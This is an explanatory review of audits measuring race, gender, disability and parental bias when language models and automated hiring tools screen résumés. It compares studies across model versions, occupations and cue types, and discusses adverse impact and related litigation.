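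Two of the fast versions, ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o) and xAI's Grok 3, had similarly small name effects. On the finance and human resources résumés, the average score for every combination of race and gender was within two points of the score without a name, and with Grok the difference was exactly zero. On the fraud résumé, both gave lower scores when there was a name, by at most about five points.

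Webster then submitted the nameless résumés for the wrong jobs.

| Résumé submitted for the human resources job | ChatGPT (fast) | Grok (fast) |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 83 | 92 |
| Fraud prevention | 61 | 92 |
| Finance | 24 | 89 |

Another test used two résumés from the service industry, neither of them suitable for a finance director. One contained finance terms in meaningless contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok scored the résumé with the finance terms 92 and the other 15. ChatGPT gave both low scores.

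The test was small, covering only three jobs and models from 2025. Webster did the testing independently and has since worked as a contractor for Microsoft, which owns one of the services. Grok's score of 15 shows that it did respond to the text, though apparently more to vocabulary than to meaning. Still, an audit of names alone would have given about the same rating to the models that were best and worst at judging résumés.

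*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separately measures whether relevant qualifications affect the decision (criterion validity) and whether irrelevant features leave it unchanged (discriminant validity). Measuring criterion validity requires knowing which candidate is better. Castleman and colleagues reject agreement with recruiters as the standard, because recruiters also make mistakes and discriminate. Instead, they build pairs in which one candidate has all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more.

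In one study, researchers had a language model write a résumé for each of 186 real job descriptions that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one to three of those qualifications to make a weaker candidate, or added one to three preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. For equal pairs, they reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and gave the two copies names, awards or affiliations that signalled different groups. Nine models compared the pairs and could decline to choose, which was the correct answer when the candidates were equally qualified.

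When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 87 or 93 percent of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-4o-mini did so in 50 or 59 percent. When the candidates differed by three qualifications, the figures rose to 99 percent for Claude and 86 or 97 percent for GPT-4o-mini. For most models, nearly all errors were failures to choose rather than choices of the weaker candidate.

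The results for software engineering jobs show how far the two kinds of validity can come apart.

| Model | Chose the better candidate | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |

Llama 3.3 declined to choose so often that it did well on equal pairs and badly on unequal ones, while Gemma did the reverse. Neither score measures a gap between groups, since a model that settled every tie at random would fail on equal pairs without favouring any group. Castleman and colleagues therefore also counted which candidates the models chose. In equal pairs where an award or affiliation made the group explicit, the models chose white men over an equal candidate 14 percent of the time and candidates from the other groups an average of 24 percent of the time.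 When one candidate was better qualified, errors favoured candidates from each group at similar rates.

The group cue seems to have mattered mainly when applicants were otherwise equally qualified. Applicants in a matched pair always are, so the gap measured between them may be larger than the effect of the same cue among applicants whose qualifications differ.

These scores are probably optimistic, because criterion validity fell by 9 points on average when the researchers used real résumés from an online forum. The framework also treats race and gender as irrelevant by definition. An employer who practised statistical discrimination would fail the test even if the employer's beliefs about the groups were accurate on average. This is a reasonable judgment about what employers ought to do, but the data cannot establish it.

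### Adverse impact

A vignette gap is a difference between applicants who are identical except for their group, whereas adverse impact, a concept in US employment law, is a difference between the people who actually applied. The basic measure of adverse impact is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant.

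The ratio for Black names was about 0.67 in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment and 0.92 in Kline and colleagues'. If these ratios had come from one employer's selection rates, only the first would have fallen below the threshold, although Kline and colleagues also found clear evidence of discrimination.

Adverse impact can also occur where a matched experiment would find no gap. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants were assessed by one vendor, pymetrics. They played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning, and the assessments did not use résumés or language models. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people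 in its database. The model then determined whether each applicant was recommended. It used only the game data, so changing an applicant's name would not have changed the recommendation.

Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 0.90 times the rate for white applicants, which is above the four-fifths threshold in US guidelines, but those guidelines apply to each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6 percent) showed adverse impact against them. The share fell to 10.6 percent after a correction for the number of tests. About 26 percent of Black applicants' applications and 15 percent of Asian applicants' went to positions with adverse impact against their group.

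The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, explains the discrepancy with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Such a tool might recommend 70 percent of Black and 50 percent of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30 and 50 percent for finance jobs. With equal numbers of applicants, the pooled rate would be 50 percent for both groups, even though the Black rate in finance would be only 0.6 times the white rate. Differences can also cancel out across occupations in language models. In the pymetrics data, however, complete reversals seem to have been rare, since only 17 of 877 positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. Pooling probably hid the problem mostly by averaging large gaps with small ones.

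Only 40 percent of applicants in the study reported their race. The researchers also did not measure whether the games predict performance at work, so the study cannot show whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs equally well. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that they had no causal evidence to explain the disparities, but guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. The disparities appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove them from each model it builds.

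New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and these audits report impact ratios, not whether the tool can identify qualified applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Workday, which says it made none of the hiring decisions, asked the judge on 10 November 2026 not to let the applicants sue as a group. The radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, gives March 2027 as the date of the class-action hearing.

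## Race and gender gaps when résumés differ only by name

Audits that change an applicant's name, and sometimes the matching pronouns, have found some language models that favour white applicants, others that favour Black applicants and others with no detectable preference. The gaps are mostly small. The simplest explanation for the disagreement comes from Gao and colleagues, who suggest that the direction of the bias reversed between 2023 models and later ones, but several other audits don't fit this pattern.

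### Fourteen models, 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues gave each model 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in having a distinctively white or a distinctively Black name. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in May 2023, is the oldest of the fourteen models. It made the same decision about both applicants in 94 percent of pairs. In 953 pairs it invited only the applicant with the white name, and in 443 only the applicant with the Black name. The callback gap in percentage points is therefore

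$$100 \times \frac{953-443}{24{,}024} = 100 \times \frac{510}{24{,}024} = 2.12.$$

A split this uneven is statistically significant under McNemar's test. The thirteen later models all leaned towards Black names, although four of the gaps could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues also compared men's and women's names for every model except Grok, using 48,048 pairs per model. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured white names or men's names, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

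| Model | Share invited | Only white name invited | Only Black name invited | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
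| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | no data |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
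| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |

The median race gap among the later models is 0.6 points. Two of the nine significant gaps, for Gemini and Grok, are no longer significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men, inviting only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. Ten of the other twelve models favoured women, most of them by less than a point, but Claude 3 Haiku by 5.8 points.

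Gao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5's racial gap as larger than the one Kline and colleagues found, but they compare it with the 1.6-point estimate for a baseline applicant. Kline and colleagues' main estimate, 2.1 points, is almost exactly the same as GPT-3.5's gap. This may be a coincidence, because employers in the Kline study contacted about a quarter of applicants and GPT-3.5 invited 91 percent. GPT-3.5 rejected roughly 10 percent of applicants with Black names and 8 percent of those with white names.

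A gap near zero can also hide a lot of inconsistency. GPT-oss-120b invited only 13 percent of applicants and made different decisions in 12 percent of the pairs, whose résumés differed only by name. Nearly half of the applicants it invited had a counterpart it rejected. These reversals favored each group about equally often, so the gap stayed small. Testing pairs with two names from the same group would show whether the reversals are related to race.

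### How far the reversal can be trusted

Gao and colleagues suggest that early models reproduced the pro-white patterns in their training text, that post-training pushed later models towards minority applicants, and that the newest methods are bringing models back to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, with gaps of +2.12 in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in March 2026. But GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, is the newest model in the study and has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The two Llama models, released four months apart in 2024, had gaps of −3.01 and −0.16.

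They also argue that the racial and gender gaps have a common cause, because models that favour white names tend to favour men's names. But the correlation between the two gaps is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results, and it falls close to zero without GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest gender gap and no significant racial gap, while Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap in favour of Black names and a modest gender gap.

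The bigger problem is that GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023, and it also invited a larger share of applicants than any other model. The study therefore can't show whether the direction of bias changed across the industry or whether GPT-3.5 was unusual.

The design was narrow in other ways. Gao and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, had it answer with one word, and switched off hidden reasoning where the interface allowed it. An employer might instead ask for a written assessment first, or use a model that reasons before it answers. The data also contain an unexplained discrepancy. GPT-oss-120b invited 13 percent of applicants in the race comparison and 45 percent in the gender comparison, although the prompt and the kind of applicant were the same. Something about how the model ran probably changed between the two comparisons, though the results within each may still be sound.

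### Real applications for teaching jobs

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and kept the 801 applicants who had both a résumé and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. They changed the name, title and pronouns, replaced the applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities chosen at random, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband.

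Eight models rated the applicants from 1 to 5. All rated women moderately higher than men, and most rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The racial differences were smaller for the two models from the French company Mistral. When Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to identify the applicants' race and gender, they usually identified the intended groups.

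They then tested whether the result held in GPT-3.5 when the prompt changed. They translated the prompt into another language and back to get four new wordings, left out the interview, dropped the request for a summary, and told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. They also replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to pupils by race. Women and minority applicants kept their advantage in every variant, though its size varied a little. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that post-training intended to correct bias is the cause, but describes this as a hypothesis.

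These results are hard to explain by a simple change between 2023 and 2024. GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority applicants here, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found. Other models from 2023, including GPT-4, also favoured these applicants.

### Women ahead, Black men behind

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew the work experience, education and skills at random from real-world distributions and gave each résumé a name that signalled race and gender. GPT-3.5 then scored the résumés from 0 to 100. The scores showed a third pattern, with Black women scoring 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

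Black men were 0.30 points behind white men, but Black women were 0.16 points ahead of white women. These gaps partly offset each other, so the average Black disadvantage was only 0.07 points, which was not significant at the 5 percent level. An audit that reported race and gender separately would have found an advantage for women and almost no racial gap. Gao and colleagues crossed race with gender in their profiles but published only the pooled gaps, so their results don't show whether Black men and Black women fared differently.

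GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average difference of a third of a point out of 100 can mean that a few applicants got a noticeably different score. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants would pass. Black women would pass 1.7 percentage points more often than comparable white men, white women 1.4 points more often, and Black men 1.4 points less often. The results held when An and colleagues added a real job advertisement to the prompt, with or without an equal opportunity statement.

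The researchers later added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Their summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models favoured women. They write in one place that most models marked down Black men, and in another that all of them did. Either way, models from 2024 still put some Black applicants at a disadvantage.

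### Two early studies and the latest results

Two widely cited 2024 studies, now mainly of historical interest, found bias against Black applicants. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. They added different names to 554 real résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions, and selected the 10 percent of résumés most similar to each job.

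A later account, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), reports that white names were ahead in 85.1 percent of tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. Men's names were ahead in 51.9 percent and women's names in 11.1 percent. Black men's names were never ahead of white men's names.

These percentages are shares of tests and don't measure the size of the gaps. Wilson and Caliskan also chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, to mirror the US population, so some of the difference could reflect how common a name is. Most importantly, an embedding model doesn't make a hiring decision or follow instructions. The result may still matter for software that ranks résumés by similarity, but it is weak evidence of how a chatbot would act as a recruiter.

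In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the chatbot model GPT-3.5 with 32 names and one résumé for each of ten occupations, requesting every score 50 times. When they asked for an overall rating from 1 to 100, white names scored 0.9 points higher than Black names, 0.8 higher than Hispanic names and 1.1 higher than Asian names. When they asked how likely the model would be to interview or hire the applicant, the racial differences were no longer significant. The study produced 48,000 scores but had little variety, with only ten résumés and four names per group.

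Armstrong and colleagues found clearer stereotypes when they asked GPT-3.5 to write a résumé for each name. The women's résumés had about 16 months less work experience than the men's, and only Asian and Hispanic names led to résumés with foreign jobs or degrees. A model can evidently associate names with stereotypes without applying them much when it scores a finished résumé.

Results from 2026 mostly point to small gaps or none. *AgentFairBench* (2026) reports that white men's names scored lowest wherever a difference survived its checks, but calls this the finding most likely to fail in a replication. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on that benchmark's profiles. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups across hiring, lending and medical triage was significant after correction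 for the number of tests.

In hiring, the callback gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, and the margin of error includes zero and excludes gaps above about half a point. This is an average across five models, so one of them could still have a gap of a full point. Black applicants also had a tiny advantage of about 0.05 points when the models rated applicants from 1 to 5. This advantage shrank when Vohra and Ravikiran let two of the models reason first, which suggests that Gao and colleagues did not miss a large bias by switching reasoning off. But the hiring test used only 12 profiles, so it covers far fewer kinds of applicant and job.

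### Four audits of GPT-3.5

Comparing audits of the same model removes most of the effect of model age.

| Audit | What GPT-3.5 did | Group cue | Gender result | Race result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answered yes or no about a list of data fields | Name | Men ahead | White names ahead |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Summarised a full application, then rated it from 1 to 5 | Name, title and pronouns | Women ahead | Minority applicants ahead |
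| An and colleagues | Scored a short résumé from 0 to 100 | Name | Women ahead | Black men behind, Black women ahead |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Scored a résumé from 1 to 100 under three prompts | Name | No significant gap | White names ahead under one prompt |

OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, and the audits did not all use the same one. This probably doesn't fully explain why their results differ, because *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé audits of the same version, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias while the other found neither.

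Audits of newer models also disagree. Llama 3.3 70B had no significant racial gap in Gao and colleagues' audit, but *FAIRE* (2025) reports that it scored Black and Asian résumés lower, with the largest bias of any model tested there. The choice of task, names or résumés can apparently change the direction of the result, so an audit of one model on one task is weak evidence about that model in general.

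### The post-training explanation

GPT-3.5 had already gone through post-training when OpenAI released it, so if post-training explains the reversal, developers must have changed their post-training methods after 2023. Comparing models by release date can't separate the effect of that change from the effects of new training text or larger models. A better test compares a base model with the same model after post-training.

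*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) made this comparison for ten pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times, across 177 occupations. The candidates differed in their qualifications, and each résumé explicitly stated the applicant's race, gender and disability status. A regression estimated how much each attribute raised the log odds of being chosen. The last column of the table is the ratio of the two estimates.

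| Difference between the candidates | Base models | After post-training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 times |
| Black instead of white | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 times |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 times |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 times |
| Grades higher by one standard deviation | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 times |

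An effect of 0.126 means a woman would beat an equally qualified man about 53 times out of 100. Wang, Shen and Thaler conclude that post-training increased the advantages of women and Black candidates about fivefold. Their finding is the most direct evidence so far that post-training affects these gaps.

But the weight on qualifications rose almost as much. The base models chose nearly at random, and post-training made them respond more strongly to everything in the résumé. Being a woman was worth about as much as 1.2 extra years of education before post-training and 1.3 afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. Much of the fivefold increase may therefore come from the models learning to do the task at all, rather than from a new preference for particular groups.

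The base models also slightly favored women and Black candidates. If models had absorbed a pro-white bias from their training text and post-training had reversed it, the base models should have favored white candidates. They might have done so if names had signaled race instead of the prompt stating it, but Wang, Shen and Thaler did not test this.

The researchers looked for a cause in the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in the study whose training data is fully public. Among 110,295 examples meant to teach safe behaviour, 5.8 percent mentioned gender and 5.1 percent mentioned race, and some of these argued for equal treatment. Inside the larger Olmo model, post-training also shifted the effect of the words "female" and "Black" on the choice, in the candidates' favour. The safety examples could plausibly have caused this shift, but showing that would require retraining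 the model without them.

### Different tasks and different cues

The task could affect the result because it determines how much information the model has about the applicant and how close the applicant is to the line between yes and no. Gao and colleagues gave their models far less information about the applicant and the job than Gaebler and colleagues did. Some audits, including *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), ask the model to choose between candidates instead of judging one. Evidence on whether wording alone changes the result is mixed. Armstrong and colleagues found a significant racial gap under only one of three prompts, but Gaebler and colleagues' four rewordings made little difference.

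Cues for the same group can convey different information. When *AgentFairBench* asked two models about the names alone, they judged the Hispanic names to belong to people born abroad in 70 and 100 percent of ratings, compared with at most 10 percent for Black and white names. A gap for Hispanic names could therefore arise because the model presumes the candidate is an immigrant. Names also suggest social class, and the audits drew theirs from different lists, so the class they suggest may differ between audits.

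*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of signalling a user's race, using 14.8 million prompts to three models. The prompts asked for medical, salary or legal advice, and signalled race through a first name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. For each prompt, the researchers measured how far the cue shifted the answer. The shifts for Black and white users had an average correlation of 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, but the correlation between different types of cue was only 0.66 for users of the same race.

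The type of cue thus mattered more than the race it signalled. Names produced little or no average difference between Black and white users, while dialect and explicit labels often produced one. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues favoured Black users and others favoured white users. If the same is true in hiring, a result based on stated race, like Wang, Shen and Thaler's, may not hold when race is signalled by names.

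One experiment could test all three explanations. Researchers could give the base and post-trained versions of open models such as Olmo 3 both Gao and colleagues' short profiles and complete applications. In each task, they would signal the same groups by names alone, by names with pronouns, and by explicit labels. Base models often fail to give a usable answer, so it would be better to compare the probabilities each model assigns to "yes" and "no" than to rely on its replies.

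If post-training is responsible, the gap should differ between a model's versions before and after post-training, whatever the task and cue, whereas if the task or cue is responsible, the gap should change within a single version. None of the name-based audits described here compared both versions of a model, so the explanation that Gao and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues both favour remains untested for the kind of cue they used.

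## How the gap changes with sector, occupation and group

A model can favor one group in some jobs and another group in others, yet have an average gap near zero. Most audits report only the average for each model. Researchers have to measure the gap separately for different kinds of job to find out whether a model's preference depends on the job.

### ChatGPT and Flemish vacancies in 2023

Lippens made this comparison in one of the first audits to follow the social-science design closely. The audit tested GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The Flemish vacancies covered 23 occupations. Each vacancy had 18 CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's name for each of nine groups: Dutch (referring to the language of Flanders), Arab, Asian, Black American, Central African, Eastern European, Hispanic, Turkish and white American.

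The other eight groups all scored lower on average than applicants with Dutch names. The penalty ranged from 1.0 points out of 100 for white American names to 2.4 for Eastern European ones. Since white Americans are not an obvious target of discrimination in Flanders, part of the penalty may come from foreign names appearing in Dutch-language materials. Language is less likely to explain the 0.9-point gap between Black and white American names. Men and women scored about the same overall, but the penalty for a Turkish name was 1.8 points larger for women than for men.

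With a cutoff of 75, GPT-3.5 would have invited 19 percent of applicants with Dutch names and 16 percent of the others, close to the usual rate in experiments on people. The table shows each group's invitation rate divided by the majority group's rate, next to Lippens's figures for human recruiters.

| Group | GPT-3.5, cutoff of 75 | Recruiters worldwide | Recruiters in Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
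| Asian | 0.81 | 0.67 | no figure |
| Eastern European | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Hispanic | 0.83 | 0.92 | no figure |
| Black | 0.84 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Arab | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 0.86 | 0.75 (all Western Asians) | 0.85 |

GPT-3.5 penalised these groups almost equally, whereas recruiters treated them very differently from one another. Lippens concludes that the model did better than the average recruiter for most groups, but warns that the names and majority groups differ too much for a formal comparison. Lowering the cutoff from 75 to 60 narrows the gap, raising the ratio for all the other groups combined from 0.85 to 0.92.

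According to Lippens, the ethnic gap appeared mainly in full-time jobs, daytime jobs and jobs that required good language skills. The evidence on working hours is weak because 97 percent of the vacancies were full-time, so the gap in full-time jobs (1.75 points) was naturally close to the overall gap (1.70). With only 60 part-time vacancies, the study could easily have missed a gap of the same size there.

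The language results are more suggestive, as the gap was larger where vacancies asked for better language skills. It was 1.3 points where the vacancy asked for good Dutch and 1.9 where it asked for very good Dutch. For English, the equivalent gaps were 1.2 and 2.0 points. All the CVs for a vacancy listed the same language skills, so the model may have given applicants with foreign names less credit for them.

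The gender gap changed direction between occupations. Lippens highlights five.

| Occupation | Share of women | Women's score minus men's |
|---|---|---|
| Sales representative | 10% | −0.53 |
| Site manager | 29% | −2.21 |
| Technical production manager | 35% | −0.66 |
| Legal assistant | 40% | +1.36 |
| Seller of clothing accessories | 48% | +2.45 |

Lippens describes this as bias against women in male-dominated jobs and against men in female-dominated ones, and cites a reanalysis of field experiments in which human recruiters showed the same pattern. But women are a minority in all five occupations, at least in the international data Lippens used. The margins of error for men and women also overlap in every occupation except site manager. This does not rule out a difference, but five occupations out of 23 are weak evidence for a general rule.

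### Opposite gaps in 98 occupations

*Automating inequality?* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, November 2026), by researchers at Bocconi University in Milan, provides much stronger evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with 60 from each model for each occupation. They assigned the applicant's gender at random in the prompt, then had models score the résumés and suggest a salary. *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) lists the models as Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.4, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

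Across all occupations, men and women received almost the same average score. But women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men in occupations where fewer than 10 percent of workers are women, and higher by about the same amount where more than 80 percent are. In a simulated first round of screening, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to get through.

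These gaps come partly from the gender label and partly from the résumés, which the models wrote differently for men and women. Women's résumés more often mentioned friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties. Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a program trained on the résumés could identify the intended gender 81 percent of the time. When the researchers changed only the stated gender on a finished résumé, the score still changed. A woman could therefore be at a disadvantage both when a model writes her résumé and when a model scores it.

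Even averaged across occupations, the models suggested salaries 1.6 percent lower for women than for men when the prompt stated the applicant's gender, or about $79 a month less on a salary of $5,000. In occupations with an especially large gender pay gap, the difference could reach $186. The models may be reproducing patterns in the labour market, where women are a minority in some occupations and a majority in others but earn less than men in most.

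The type of cue mattered here too. When only a name signalled gender, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT-5.4 tended to suggest higher pay for them. Instructions did not help much. Asking the models to be neutral changed little, and asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent, according to SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026).

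Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, told SMC España that the cancelling gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted each other. They may explain some of the contradictions. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, tested only teaching jobs, where a preference for women fits the pattern. But the mix of jobs can't explain all of them, because An and colleagues found an average advantage for women across 20 entry-level jobs, and Gao and colleagues found one in most of their models across thousands of postings.

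Carrasco Farré also argues that a model can seem fair on average without being fair in any single occupation. That is possible, but the reported gaps come from the most segregated occupations, and a gap that reverses between them is likely to be small in some less segregated ones. His advice to audit each occupation separately is sound whether or not he is right about this.

The researchers registered the experiment in May 2024, before the oldest of the six models, Llama 3.3, came out later that year, so they could not have fitted the original design to these models' answers. The public part of the registration, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), lists gender differences in the generated CVs and in screening rates as the main outcomes. It does not mention splitting occupations by their share of women, though the full analysis plan, which is not public, may.

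### Callbacks for real job postings

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, used 332,044 real postings from an Indian government job portal and no résumés. They asked six small open models which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", should get an interview.

Ministral chose the woman in 1.4 percent of cases, Llama 3.1 in 41 percent and Gemma in 87 percent. These figures are not comparable with callback gaps from résumé audits, because the two candidates differed only in gender and even a slight preference could determine every choice.

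An overall preference this strong also hides differences between jobs, since a model that almost always picks the man has little room to vary. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi therefore used the probability that each model gave to choosing the woman. For each model, they moved the cutoff until women received half of the recommendations, then measured how unevenly the model spread men and women across occupations. Their measure, the dissimilarity index, is

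$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|\frac{w_i}{W}-\frac{m_i}{M}\right|.$$

Here $w_i$ and $m_i$ are the numbers of women and men recommended in occupation $i$, and $W$ and $M$ are the totals. The index $D$ is 0 if both genders have the same distribution across occupations and 1 if they never share an occupation. For example, if there are two occupations with 100 postings each, and the model recommends women for 70 postings in one and 30 in the other, $D$ is 0.40. The six models ranged from 0.21 for Granite and Qwen to 0.38 for Gemma, so all of them sorted men and women into different occupations to some degree. Men did better in construction and extraction, for example, and women in personal care and service.

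Most models also recommended women for lower-paid jobs. The wage penalty was about 9 percent (9 log points) for Llama 3.1 and about 57 percent (84 log points) for Ministral. But Llama 3 recommended women for jobs that paid about 16 percent more. Only 36 percent of the postings gave a salary range, so the wage results may not apply to the rest.

The persona in the prompt also changed the results. Llama 3.1 chose the woman in 11 percent of cases when the prompt described a disagreeable personality, and in more than 95 percent when it described one very open to new experience. Occupational segregation fell with the disagreeable persona and rose with the open one, so a model can choose more women overall and still sort them more strongly into particular jobs.

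### Other countries and groups

The gap also reverses between occupations in Mexico. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) generated over 14,000 CVs in six occupational categories and changed only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs scored higher with a man's name and gender for traditionally masculine jobs such as truck driver, while men's CVs scored higher with a woman's name and gender for nursing and primary school teaching.

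Other audits fit this pattern less well. In *FAIRE*, GPT-4o scored women 0.10 points above men in engineering and 0.04 above in information technology, but 0.12 below in human resources and 0.08 below in both teaching and healthcare. This is nearly the opposite of the usual stereotypes, although differences this small, on scores of around 4, could be noise. Across the ten fields, the gaps average almost exactly zero.

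Rozado found that models choosing between two CVs preferred women's names, and that this preference did not reverse from one profession to another, as the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* summarises. The models treated men and women almost equally when they scored each CV alone. Whether a model's preference varies with the job may therefore depend on how the researcher asks it to judge the CVs.

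Most of the evidence about occupations concerns gender. Research on other groups usually reports only an average across occupations, but it shows that a model can favour one disadvantaged group without favouring another. In Wang, Shen and Thaler's study, the models that favoured women and Black candidates penalised disabled candidates. The penalty was about the same as for having six months to a year less education.

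Post-training made the disability penalty 152 percent larger. But it increased the weight on education and work experience even more, so the penalty seems to have shrunk relative to these qualifications.

Parents may face a penalty too. Pursuit's *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents* describes an experiment in which researchers had ChatGPT rate CVs for a range of occupations. Testing for parenthood as well as gender is useful because a model could treat women and men alike on average while marking down mothers, or parents of either gender.

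### Public and private employers

Sector and occupation are separate variables, since a nurse can work for a public or private hospital and an accountant can work in almost any industry. Few model audits vary the sector explicitly. In *JobFair*, Wang and colleagues found that bias against men was strongest in healthcare, but they used different résumés for each industry, so the résumés could also explain the result. Hoffmann and colleagues varied the industry of a freelancer's former employer, which describes the applicant rather than the job.

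None of these studies randomised whether the employer was public or private. Comparing results across audits can't isolate the effect of sector, because the audits differ in other ways too. Gaebler and colleagues tested jobs in a public school district and Gao and colleagues tested jobs at large companies, but the two studies also used different occupations, applications and prompts. The Indian postings record whether the employer is a company, a government body or a non-governmental organisation, so researchers could start by comparing the gaps across those employer types.

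An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could change only the employer in an advertisement, for example from a city council to a private firm, and estimate the interaction between sector and group.

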